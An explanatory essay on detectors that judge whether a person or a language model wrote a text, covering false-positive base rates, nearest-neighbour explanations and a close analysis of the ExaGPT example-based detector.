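# Similar examples as evidence of who wrote a text, and whether they help people judge

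## Judging who wrote a text, and explaining a verdict by similar examples

An authorship judgement is a decision about who or what wrote a text. The older question is which of several people wrote it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, added the question of whether a person or a model wrote it. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey of research on both questions, treats them as separate problems, along with identifying which model produced a text and handling texts that people and models wrote together. A detector is a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) that labels a text only as human-written or machine-generated. If it labels a student's essay as human-written, that doesn't show whether the student wrote the essay or paid someone else to write it.

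Some detectors justify their label with similar examples, which are passages from other texts of known origin that resemble passages in the text being judged. These examples are meant to help readers decide how far to trust the label.

A court case shows why a reader might want such help. In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University, in New York State, handed in an essay for a course on world civilization. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a commercial service for checking student work, got an AI score of 100% and reported him for misconduct. The student denied using AI to write it. His parents tried two other detectors, and he said both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. The university upheld the finding. In January 2026 the judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled it because the professor had since sent the student an email that undercut the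 accusation, and because the university had denied the student an adviser, ignored the two other results and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. These grounds do not establish who wrote the essay. According to Newsday, the university said the professor had based his judgment on the essay's content and his ten years of grading as well as the score.

Still, anyone in his position would have had a 100% and two zeros, and nothing in the three numbers to help choose between them.

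### What a score gives a teacher to check

The Turnitin report gives a percentage and highlights some of the text. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, a guide for instructors, the percentage is the share of the essay's prose that the model flags as probably machine-generated. A score of 100% means that the model flagged all of the prose, though it is easy to misread as certainty. The highlights show which prose was flagged but not why. For results from 1% to 19%, the teacher sees an asterisk instead of a number because false alarms are more common in that range. The guide warns instructors not to act against a student on the score alone.

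Most detectors output only a label, as Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) observe in *ExaGPT*, which presents a detector that also shows examples. A teacher given only a label or score cannot inspect anything behind it. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) recommends that its instructors avoid detectors, and this is one of its main objections. It cites Washington State University, where a third of the review-board cases about alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 were dismissed because a detector's result was the only evidence.

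In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue against using detectors in education. They warn that if a second detector agrees with the first, the agreement may only reflect flaws the detectors share. That warning seems right, though a little too strong as a general rule, since two detectors that err on different essays would give a teacher more information than one does. But the teacher can't find out how far their errors overlap.

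### False positives, counted over 1,000 essays

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as machine-generated. Turnitin claims a rate below 1% for its own detector on documents that it scores at 20% or more.

It is tempting to conclude that a flagged essay is then 99% certain to be machine-written. That does not follow, and Bassett and colleagues show why with a count. Take 1,000 essays and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and correctly flags 90% of machine-written ones. If 100 of the essays came from a model, the detector flags 90 of those, plus 9 of the 900 that people wrote. So 90 flags out of 99 are right. With the same detector and a different class, the answer changes:

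| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that get flagged. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs a different number, the chance that a human wrote it. Even vendors confuse the two. Turnitin gives a false-positive rate of around 4% for single sentences, but explains it as a 4% chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written.

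With Bassett and colleagues' two rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong if more than about 11 essays in 1,000 are machine-written, and a university could have decent grounds for thinking that its own figure is higher. The rates therefore don't quite support their conclusion that a score can never show misconduct to be more likely than not, which they base on the fact that nobody knows how many essays in a class are machine-written.

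The 1% false-positive rate is the less reliable figure. To measure it, developers need texts that they know people wrote, and Turnitin used 700,000 papers submitted before 2019. Bassett and colleagues doubt that students today write as students did then. The rate also depends heavily on who is writing. Mount Royal University reports that Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays by non-native writers of English, and that the detectors flagged 61.3% of them on average. At that rate, if the 900 human-written essays in the count above were all by such writers, a detector would flag about 550 of them along with 90 of the 100 machine-written essays, and a flag would be right 14% of the time. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a guest post for a British higher-education think tank, describes another study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments.

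Newer detectors may well do better than those of 2023. The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041% for its latest model, or one false flag in about 24,000 documents, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*. If that rate held for every group of writers, the number of machine-written essays in the class would hardly matter, because a thousand honest students would produce only about 0.04 false flags. But the figure comes from the company itself, and a teacher can't test it on the essay in hand.

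An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, so researchers who compare detectors usually report accuracy at a fixed false-positive rate. A typical detector computes a score for each text and flags those above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it flags fewer human-written texts but also misses more machine-written ones. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of human-written texts, and then count how many texts of both kinds it labels correctly.

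Koike and colleagues do this on test sets with one machine-written text for every human-written one. In such a set of 1,000 essays, the detector wrongly flags 5 of the 500 human-written essays and gets the other 495 right. An accuracy of 90% then means it also caught 405 of the 500 machine-written ones. A detector that caught almost none would still reach about 50%, so that is the practical minimum for this measure. The even split also makes the detector's flags more reliable than they would be if machine-written essays were rare. Here 405 of its 410 flags are right, but in a class with only 10 machine-written essays in 1,000, its flags would be right 45% of the time.

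### Examples as the reason for a verdict

All these rates summarize a detector's performance over many texts, but the teacher is judging one essay. An explanation is supposed to give the teacher information about that essay.

A similar-example explanation presents labelled examples that resemble the item judged as the reason for a classifier's verdict. With such an explanation, the Adelphi professor could have clicked on a sentence of the essay and seen, for example, ten passages close to it in wording or meaning, eight labelled "language model" and two labelled "human". The passages come from a datastore, a collection of texts already labelled by origin. ExaGPT, a detector built by Koike and colleagues, has this kind of display.

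A verdict can also be explained without similar examples. Word highlighting marks the words in the essay that counted most towards the verdict. Feature weights are numbers that show how much each measured property of the text, such as sentence length or the predictability of the wording, contributed. Written reasons explain the verdict in prose. These explanations mostly help a teacher look more closely at the essay itself, whereas similar examples provide other texts to compare it with.

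Similar examples appeal partly because a teacher can compare two passages without knowing any statistics. A feature weight of 0.3 for sentence length means little to someone who has never fitted a model. There is also a psychological argument. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real examples, connects them with case-based reasoning, in which a person handles a new problem by retrieving a similar old one, reusing its solution, revising it where it doesn't fit and keeping the result for next time. The survey gives the example of somebody learning a new video game, who starts from the games they already know. According to the survey, the approach has caught on in fields such as medicine, where a system has to justify its outputs.

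Koike and colleagues claim that people judge a text's origin by checking whether it shares more passages with human or with machine writing. They base their design on this claim, but their experiments don't test it. A teacher might instead go by a sudden change in the student's style, or by a reference that doesn't exist.

### The difference from a plagiarism report

An example-based display looks much like a plagiarism report, which sets a student's paragraph beside the published paragraph it duplicates. Teachers already know such reports, which is probably a large part of why the display feels natural.

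Copied text and generated text leave different kinds of evidence, though. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that copied text had a real, dated source and the match held up in a hearing, whereas generated text has no source to match. According to guidance from the University of Regina, the instructor therefore can't verify the detector's result independently, and the student can't review and challenge it.

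Similar examples support a detector's verdict less directly than a matched source supports a charge of plagiarism. When a plagiarism report matches a paragraph, the claim is that the student's words came from that paragraph, and anyone can open the source and look. The passages a detector retrieves from its datastore are only texts that resemble the essay, written by other people or generated from other prompts. The student has very likely never seen them, and the model that supposedly wrote the essay didn't copy them either. A teacher can verify the resemblance, but inferring authorship from it takes a further argument, and a teacher used to plagiarism reports could easily miss that.

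### Three questions to ask of the examples

An explanation by examples is faithful if the examples reflect how the detector reached its verdict. This is the case when a detector is built to decide by counting the labels of the passages it retrieves. Many explanations are instead post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the verdict, for a classifier that works in some other way. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments in which people decide with a classifier's help, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) note that researchers have doubts about how well post hoc explanations match the model they describe. Even when the examples are the right ones, a reader can mistake why the model treated them as similar. Poché and colleagues illustrate this with two objects that are both red and round, where a person may suppose that the colour made them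 similar when the model used the shape.

Even examples that faithfully reflect how a detector reached its verdict may not be evidence of who wrote the text, because the detector may rely on similarities that have nothing to do with authorship. Some teachers already make a similar comparison by giving a chatbot the essay question and looking for similarities between its answer and the student's. Bassett and colleagues object that a student and a model answering the same question, under the same academic conventions, will often arrive at similar structures and phrasing anyway. They also suspect that a teacher who runs this comparison is already suspicious and will notice the similarities more than the differences. A datastore of both human and machine texts is better than one chatbot answer, since the text may turn out to be closer to the human passages. But some of the similarities may still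 come from a shared topic or shared conventions.

Only an experiment with people can show whether seeing the examples helps them decide better. The most direct kind is a verification task, in which participants see a verdict with its evidence and say whether the verdict is correct. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict does harm by encouraging over-reliance, which means accepting a classifier's verdict when it is wrong. If half the verdicts in a verification task are wrong, a participant who accepts all of them scores 50%, however persuasive the examples were. Researchers also have to compare the results with how well the same people do without the examples, because some people who use language models a lot are already very good at spotting machine-written text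 unaided.

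## How nearest neighbours produce a classification and when they explain one

The k-nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest classifier that decides by similar examples. It stores labelled items and classifies a new item by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the k stored items closest to it under a chosen measure of similarity. The designer picks k, often an odd number so that two classes can't tie. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea back about a thousand years to the *Book of Optics*, in which the scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognize objects by sight.

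### Five neighbours and three ways to count them

To find the closest items, a program needs a distance. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, start with a basic one that adds up the differences between two items over all their measured features:

$$d(q, x) = \sum_f w_f\,|q_f - x_f|$$

Here q is the new item, x is a stored one, and $w_f$ is the weight on feature f. For a text, a feature might be average sentence length. Many text systems compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a span (a run of consecutive words or word pieces), and a program can measure how similar two texts or spans are by how close their lists are.

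In the plain rule each neighbour has one vote, and the total for a class A is

$$\text{Vote}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 1(y_i = A)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of the i-th neighbour, and $1(y_i = A)$ equals 1 if that label is A and 0 if it isn't. The class with the larger total wins. The distance-weighted rule makes closer neighbours count for more by dividing each vote by the distance:

$$\text{Vote}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d(q, x_i)}\,1(y_i = A)$$

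Cunningham and Delany also give a version based on the psychologist Roger Shepard's work, which uses $e^{-d}$ instead of $1/d$. A vote then never exceeds 1, whereas under $1/d$ a single near-duplicate can outvote all the other neighbours.

Suppose a detector retrieves these five passages for a paragraph of a student's essay:

| Passage | Label | Distance | Plain vote | Vote by 1/d | Vote by e^(−d) |
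|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | machine | 0.20 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | machine | 0.25 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | human | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | human | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 5 | human | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.47 |

Plain voting gives a verdict of "human", three votes to two. Weighting the votes by $1/d$ gives "machine", 9.00 to 5.33, because the two closest passages came from a model. Weighting them by $e^{-d}$ gives "human" again, 1.69 to 1.60. The teacher would see the same five passages each time. If the display left out the distances, she could reasonably think a "machine" verdict contradicted the examples.

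### How often the rule errs

In 1966 Peter Hart, a student, asked Thomas Cover at Stanford whether classifying an example by its single nearest neighbour had any good theoretical properties. In 1967 they published a bound on the method's error. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) restates this bound before deriving more detailed results.

If a share η of the texts with the same representation (the same feature values or embedding) is machine-written, the best possible classifier gives them all the majority label and is wrong about the minority. When η is 0.9, it is wrong about 10% of them. Its average error over all texts is the Bayes error, R*, and no classifier that uses the same kind of representation can do better.

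Now use one neighbour. If the store is large enough, the neighbour lies at practically the same point as the new text, so its label is like a second independent draw with the same odds. The rule errs if the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). For η = 0.9 that is 18%. After averaging over all texts, the error R of the one-neighbour rule satisfies

$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

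If the best possible classifier errs 5% of the time, one neighbour errs at most 9.5% of the time. Cover later suggested in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Cover, 1982) that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. If k, the number of neighbours used, also grows with the number of stored examples but becomes an ever smaller fraction of it, the error rate falls to R*, that of the best possible classifier.

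The bound holds only in the limit of an infinitely large datastore, and only if the stored and new items are independent draws from the same population. At each point, either η must also be continuous or the point must have positive probability, so that exact repeats occur. Later work removed this technical condition in Euclidean space for the version in which k grows. The population condition matters far more for a detector. A student may use a language model released after the developers collected their examples, or write in a genre that the datastore hardly covers, and then the bound no longer applies.

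R* can also be large, and the bound is still true when it is. If an embedding discards whatever distinguishes human from machine writing, half of all verdicts will be wrong no matter how many examples the datastore contains.

When the store is finite, the vote also depends partly on chance. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that this problem is concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where the neighbourhood is mixed. Suppose 60% of the texts around an essay are machine-written. Ten neighbours drawn from those texts would include eight or more labelled "machine" about 17% of the time, so an eight-to-two display can come from a region that is close to evenly split. A larger k makes the vote steadier but also brings in passages less like the essay.

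### The exemplar model of human categorization

Psychologists have a model of human judgement with nearly the same formula. In the context model of Medin and Schaffer (1978), a person classifies a new object by its similarity to remembered members of each category, which psychologists call exemplars. Nosofsky (1986) generalized it. Leaving out a term for bias towards one answer, the probability that a person puts item q in category A is

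$$P(A \mid q) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-c\,d(q, x_i)}}{\sum_{\text{all } i} e^{-c\,d(q, x_i)}}$$

The numerator sums the item's similarity to every remembered member of A, and the denominator sums its similarity to every remembered member of all the categories. The constant c is the person's sensitivity, or how steeply similarity falls with distance. The distance d includes weights like the $w_f$ above, which here represent how much attention the person pays to each feature.

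In Medin and Schaffer's original version, each feature on which two objects differ multiplies their similarity by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.2, one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.2 and two leave 0.04. For features that either match or don't, multiplying these factors is equivalent to adding up distances in the exponent.

With c = 1, the top line is the $e^{-d}$ vote from the table, except that it covers everything the person remembers instead of only k items. If people do classify by adding up similarities to examples, an explanation by examples gives them material in a form they already use. This is a decent reason to expect similar examples to suit human readers, and it is more specific than the general appeal to case-based reasoning, but it depends on a disputed theory. On the rival prototype view, people compare an object with an average or typical member of each category,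 so five individual passages would suit them less well.

Even if the exemplar model is right, a reader may not weigh the examples as the classifier did, because the sensitivity (c) and the attention weights depend on the reader. With the five distances from the table, the formula gives a 49% chance that a reader with c = 1 would answer "machine", and a 65% chance for a reader with c = 3. This calculation uses the detector's distances for both readers. Real readers may judge the distances differently, because what strikes a person as similar may not be what the embedding measures.

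The setting also differs from that of typical experiments on the model, in which participants learn the categories by sorting objects and hearing whether they were right, and then rely on memory. A teacher looking at a detector's display has a handful of passages that a program picked out, but she also remembers hundreds of student essays, which on this model enter her sum as well. The model is also not a standard of good judgement, because a person could follow it exactly and still be wrong about who wrote the essay.

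### Neighbours that decide, and neighbours inside a network

If the votes of the displayed passages decide the classification, the display shows its actual last step. Cunningham and Delany count this as an advantage of nearest-neighbour classifiers, provided that looking at the neighbours is useful as an explanation. Chen and Shah suggest that a practitioner can use the neighbours behind a wrong prediction to work out how to choose a better distance measure. A teacher can't change the distance measure, but she can see which passages the detector counted. ExaGPT applies the same idea to short spans of a text.

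The drawback of the nearest-neighbour rule is that it may be less accurate than neural networks on very difficult tasks. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. The last layer usually converts its list into a probability for each class. None of these steps compares the input with examples.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, keep the trained network but replace its last step. They run every training item through the network and record the output of each layer. When a new item arrives, their program finds the k training items with the closest outputs at each layer separately and collects their labels. For each candidate class A it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

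$$\alpha(q, A) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{number of neighbours whose label is not } A$$

To judge whether a count is high, the program compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled items that the developers kept out of training. It then predicts the class for which the largest share of calibration items had at least as much disagreement as the new item.

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer, and 750 calibration items on two of their three datasets. A text detector built this way with four layers would have 300 neighbours for each essay. If 240 are labelled "machine" and 60 "human", the disagreement is 60 for "machine" and 240 for "human". Suppose 300 of the 750 calibration texts had a disagreement of 60 or more, and only 15 had a disagreement of 240 or more. The shares are 0.40 for "machine" and 0.02 for "human", so the verdict is "machine". The method also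 reports a confidence of 0.98, which is 1 minus the second-highest share, and a credibility of 0.40, which is the highest share. Low credibility is a warning that the training data offer little support for any verdict.

Such a warning would be useful in a detector, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns k neighbours, even for a text unlike anything in the store. In tests with distorted images and images from classes absent from the training data, credibility averaged below 10%, while the ordinary networks reported 20% to 50% confidence. However, the count depends on the neighbours' labels and not on their distance, so an unusual text could still get high credibility if its distant neighbours happened to agree.

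The change barely affects accuracy. On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the new procedure stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested it on text tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original on every task.

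Two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree on individual texts. The neighbours explain the verdict of the new procedure, so a university that ran the original network and displayed these neighbours beside its output would be explaining a different classifier. The neighbours' labels can also be misread. Papernot and McDaniel use the labels from the training set, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe storing the network's own predictions as the labels. In a detector of the second kind, "human" beside a passage would mean only that the network had classified it as human-written, but a teacher would surely take it to mean that a person was known to have written it.

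### Examples attached to another classifier

In a third arrangement, the examples are post hoc. Poché and colleagues describe this as a twin system, in which a nearest-neighbour search runs alongside the classifier it is supposed to explain. The main choice is where to measure distance. If the search compares the raw inputs, the neighbours show something about the data but little about the classifier.

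Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 to measure distance at the network's last hidden layer, just before the output. The output depends only on the numbers in that layer, so items with nearly the same numbers there will get nearly the same output. Kenny and Keane's method, COLE, instead estimates how much each feature contributed to the network's prediction for each item, then looks for items with a similar pattern of contributions. Two essays on different topics could be close neighbours under COLE if the network had flagged both mainly for predictable wording. Poché and colleagues caution that researchers have questioned whether such contribution scores capture what goes on inside a network.

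Both methods tie the search to the classifier, and their neighbours can show a reader which items the network treats as similar. But the network doesn't use those neighbours' labels to classify the new item. The search can even return an example that the network puts in the other class. Poché and colleagues regard this as a major problem because the example appears to contradict the network's classification.

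A trained network does depend on its training items in another way, because training on different items would have produced a different network. Influence functions estimate that dependence. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the direct approach would be to delete one training item, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but that repeating this for every item would take far too much computation for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017) instead calculate how the model's parameters would shift if one item counted slightly more in training, and use this to find the items most responsible for a given prediction. Those items need not resemble the text being classified. A single mislabelled essay might influence many verdicts on texts unlike it, so a display of influential items would mislead a teacher who took it for a list of similar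 ones.

### Relabelling or removing the examples

A tester can check fairly simply whether displayed examples are a faithful explanation by swapping their labels or deleting them from the store, then running the classifier again.

If a two-class nearest-neighbour classifier displays all the passages that vote, swapping every label must reverse the classification. In the table above, the plain vote would change from 3–2 for "human" to 3–2 for "machine", and both weighted totals would swap too. If the classification doesn't change, the displayed passages did not determine it.

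Deleting the five passages is a less decisive test, because the next five replace them in the vote and may well agree with them. The verdict would then survive even though the deleted passages had produced it. Brandsæter and Glad give the limiting case, in which the datastore holds k + l identical items and deleting l of them changes nothing. A datastore with many answers from one language model to the same prompt could come close to this. Deletion measures how far the verdict depends on those particular passages, which a teacher might also want to know, since a verdict that changes when two of them are removed is fragile.

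The four-layer detector uses 300 neighbours, but a display could reasonably hold only about ten passages. Changing ten of the 300 labels would rarely reverse a verdict, so the passages shown only partly explain it. They are a sample of the evidence, and the reader has to trust whoever chose them.

Twin systems fail the basic form of the test, because relabelling the examples in the search program's store changes the display but not the classifier's verdict. A fairer version is to alter the examples in the training data and retrain the network, which tests whether it learned its verdict from them. Duplicates are a problem again here, because a network trained on two copies of an essay will hardly change if one is removed. Influence functions don't solve this, since they rely on the model changing only a little, and Koh and Liang leave the effect of removing whole groups of examples as an open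 problem.

Brandsæter and Glad propose dividing the training data into groups and crediting each group with its average effect over all possible orders of adding the groups. Suppose two groups are copies of each other and either alone is enough to produce a verdict. Deleting one at a time would give both a score of zero. Their method gives each half the credit, because each comes before the other in half of the orders. For a detector, a group might be the essays from one university or the output of one language model. The method requires retraining the detector on many combinations of groups.

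### The choice of neighbours stays unexplained

As Cunningham and Delany explain, a nearest-neighbour classifier first finds the neighbours and then derives a class from them. A display of the voting neighbours completely explains how the class was derived, but it shows only that these passages came out closest, not why.

The distance formula used in the first stage can decide the classification. Cunningham and Delany give an example with three points on a grid, A at (1, 1), B at (5, 1) and C at (4, 4). If distance is the number of steps along the grid, B is 4 away from A and C is 6 away. In a straight line they are 4 and 4.24 away, so B is still closer. Both formulas belong to a family that gives increasing weight to the largest difference. Under the next formula in the family, B is still 4 away but C is only 3.78 away, so C becomes the nearest neighbour. If B were a human-written text and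 C a machine-written one, the classification of A would depend on which formula the designer had chosen, and each display would look equally convincing.

With two coordinates, a reader could check the arithmetic. An embedding typically has hundreds of coordinates, which a network learned and which have no names, so nobody can say in ordinary terms why one passage is closer than another. Chen and Shah point out that random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, are weighted nearest-neighbour methods with a learned distance, but few people would call a random forest transparent for that reason. A classifier can therefore be hard to understand even when it works by letting neighbours vote, and most of the difficulty can lie in how it measures distance.

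Wallace and colleagues probe the first stage from outside by deleting one word of a text at a time and measuring how far the neighbours' support for the verdict drops. This shows which words that support depends on. On film reviews averaging about 20 words, the method marked 3.65 words per review as important, against 5.79 when they measured the drop in the network's ordinary confidence. It also coped better with words such as "terribly" in "terribly impressive", which the confidence-based method consistently treated as strongly negative. The comparison rests largely on the researchers' own reading of the highlighted words. The method may also mark no word as important when a review expresses its praise in, say, four different words, because deleting any one of them barely affects the neighbours.

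## How a detector retrieves similar passages and reaches a verdict

ExaGPT, which Koike and colleagues published in final form in July 2026, applies nearest-neighbour voting to short spans of a text instead of the whole text. It finds the ten closest matches for each span, picks spans that cover the text without overlapping, and averages the votes for those spans.

### Ten matches for every span

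The program first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It then takes every run of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens as a span. A text of m tokens (at least 20) has 20m − 190 spans, so a 300-token essay has 5,810, nearly all of them overlapping.

ExaGPT computes an embedding for each span using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns every token into a list of numbers that also reflects the tokens around it, and ExaGPT averages the lists for the tokens in the span. BERT does this in layers, and Koike and colleagues use the output of the second layer because its matches balanced shared wording and shared meaning well in a pilot study.

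ExaGPT compares the span's embedding with those of the spans in the datastore by cosine similarity and retrieves the k = 10 most similar spans. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Koike and colleagues chose ten because smaller numbers gave worse detection and a reader can still look through ten.

Each span t of n tokens then gets three scores. If $c_j$ is the similarity of the j-th match and $l_j$ its label, they are

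$$L(t) = n, \qquad R(t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j, \qquad P(t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1(l_j = \text{machine})$$

L is the length score. R, the reliability score, is the average similarity of the matches. P, the prediction score, is the share of matches that came from a language model.

Koike and colleagues print one span with all its matches. It has 19 tokens, comes from a machine-written text, and describes a novel published in 1993 about a young Jewish slave. These are its neighbours:

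| What the matching span is about | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A book from 1936 about three orphaned sisters | machine | 0.92 |
| A novel from 2012 about a young woman | machine | 0.92 |
| A novel from 2010 about a man named Michael Beard | machine | 0.90 |
| The Song of Solomon | machine | 0.90 |
| A book from 1963 that became a Disney film | machine | 0.90 |
| A film about somebody young | machine | 0.90 |
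| The second book of a trilogy in the Xanth series | human | 0.89 |
| A novel from 1959 set in the Arctic | machine | 0.89 |
| The third novel in the Dahak trilogy | human | 0.89 |
| A writer's semi-autobiographical novel | machine | 0.89 |

The reliability score is 0.90. Eight of the ten matches are machine-written, so the prediction score is 0.8. This does not mean there is an 80% chance that a model wrote the span. Each match counts equally, however similar it is to the span, but weighting the matches by similarity would barely change the score here, to 0.802.

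The formulas require each match to have as many tokens as the span, but the match about a film is only eight words long. Either the search also returns shorter spans or the table truncates some matches.

### Choosing the spans that count

The 5,810 spans of a 300-token essay can't all go on the screen, because each word would belong to dozens of them. ExaGPT therefore cuts the essay into consecutive spans and uses only those. It looks for the cut with the highest average score

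$$S(T) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\alpha\,L^{\text{std}}(t_h) + (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{std}}(t_h)\right]$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the spans in the cut T. The superscript means that the program has put both scores on a common scale, using their mean and variance in a separate set of texts. A span can then score below zero if it is shorter or has poorer matches than usual. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much length counts against similarity.

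Suppose the average span has 8 tokens with a standard deviation of 5, and the average reliability is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The span about the novel is then 2.2 standard deviations above average in length and 1.0 above in reliability. With α = 0.5, it scores 1.6, while a two-token phrase with near-identical matches and a reliability of 0.97 scores 0.6. With α = 0.25, the short phrase scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.3. Lowering α therefore favours close matches, even if they are only a word or two long, over passages long enough for a person to compare.

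The segmentation is meant to make the result easier to understand, but Koike and colleagues chose the α that gave the best detection on their validation texts. Giving more weight to length generally made detection worse.

ExaGPT chooses how to cut the text into spans using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. It works from left to right. At each position, it tries every span that could end there, attaches it to the best cut stored for the tokens before that span, and keeps the combination with the highest average. It then traces the stored choices backwards to recover the spans. The 300-token essay can be cut in about 10^90 ways, too many to try, but this method needs only 5,810 comparisons.

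This shortcut can miss the highest average, although it would find the highest total. Suppose the program can cover the first 19 tokens with one span that scores 1.6 or with three that score 1.0 each. It keeps the single span because 1.6 is the better average. If the next span scores −0.5, the average becomes (1.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55, while the three-span option would have given (3.0 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. A bad span lowers an average less when it already includes more spans, but the program has already discarded the option that would have come out ahead.

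A correct version would store the best total at each position for every possible number of spans. For a fixed number of spans, the highest total also gives the highest average. This would take fewer than two million steps for the same essay, which is negligible compared with searching millions of embeddings.

The printed algorithm also starts each list of scores with a zero and includes that zero in the average. The counterexample still holds, because the single span scores higher at first (0.80 to 0.75) and then lower (0.37 to 0.50). But a route replaces the initial zero only if its average is positive, so an essay that opens with poorly matched phrases could have no spans for its first few words. This may just be a slip in the pseudocode, and the code Koike and colleagues released may handle both cases differently.

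The flaw probably matters little for accuracy. When Koike and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 on ChatGPT's texts, the detector still ranked the texts almost as well, even though this should change the cuts far more than an occasional wrong choice does. The flaw matters more for the display, because a teacher may be looking at spans that are not the best ones even by ExaGPT's own measure.

### The averaged verdict and the coloured display

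The overall score of a text is the plain average of the prediction scores of its chosen spans:

$$P_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} P(t_h)$$

If it exceeds a threshold ε, the verdict is "machine", and otherwise "human".

The display colours each span blue if its prediction score is above 0.5, red if it is below and green if it is exactly 0.5. Koike and colleagues note that the colours are only for readability, because ExaGPT classifies the whole text and not each span. When a teacher moves the cursor over a span, a box shows its ten matches, their similarities and how their labels are split. Koike and colleagues also tried the display on four people.

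The colours can mislead because all spans count equally in the average, whatever their length. For example, a short text might consist of the 19-token span, which scores 0.8, and three single-token spans that score 0.3 each. The average would be 0.425, even though 19 of the 22 tokens are blue. If each token counted equally, the score would be 0.73.

The threshold may also differ from 0.5, the score at which the colours change, because developers set it to reach a chosen false-positive rate. For example, five spans with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.56. With a threshold of 0.6, the verdict is "human", even though three spans are blue and only one is red. A teacher who doesn't know the threshold could mistake this for an error.

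Even so, the matches faithfully explain the voting. Readers can inspect every match that counts towards the verdict, and ExaGPT chooses the spans without using the labels, so it doesn't pick spans because they favour its verdict. Swapping all the labels in the datastore would turn an overall score of 0.56 into 0.44. That would reverse the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.6, where both scores mean "human". Readers who apply the swap test from simple majority voting here therefore need to check the score as well as the verdict.

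The amount of evidence is a more practical difficulty. If the spans in a 300-token essay averaged ten tokens, the essay would have 30 spans and 300 matches in total, and few teachers would read them all.

### Accuracy on three older models

Koike and colleagues tested ExaGPT on English texts from M4, a public collection that pairs human-written texts with machine-written ones. The texts come from Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the how-to site WikiHow and arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The machine-written ones come from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Dolly-v2, a smaller model that anyone can download. For each of the twelve combinations of source and model, they used 2,000 pairs as the datastore, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

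They compared it with three detectors that also offer some explanation. RoBERTa is a neural network that they trained on the same 2,000 pairs, with a tool called SHAP to highlight the words that moved its verdict. LR-GLTR is a simpler trained classifier that uses how predictable a language model finds each word. DNA-GPT compares a text with fresh output from a language model. The table gives accuracy at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over the four kinds of text:

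| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Dolly-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT | 92.7% | 92.3% | 70.8% |
| LR-GLTR | 84.4% | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa | 68.9% | 75.1% | 66.4% |
| DNA-GPT | 66.4% | 55.3% | 66.9% |

Half the texts were machine-written, so an accuracy of 92.7% means ExaGPT caught about 86% of ChatGPT's texts. Its accuracy of 70.8% on Dolly-v2 means it caught about 43% of that model's texts.

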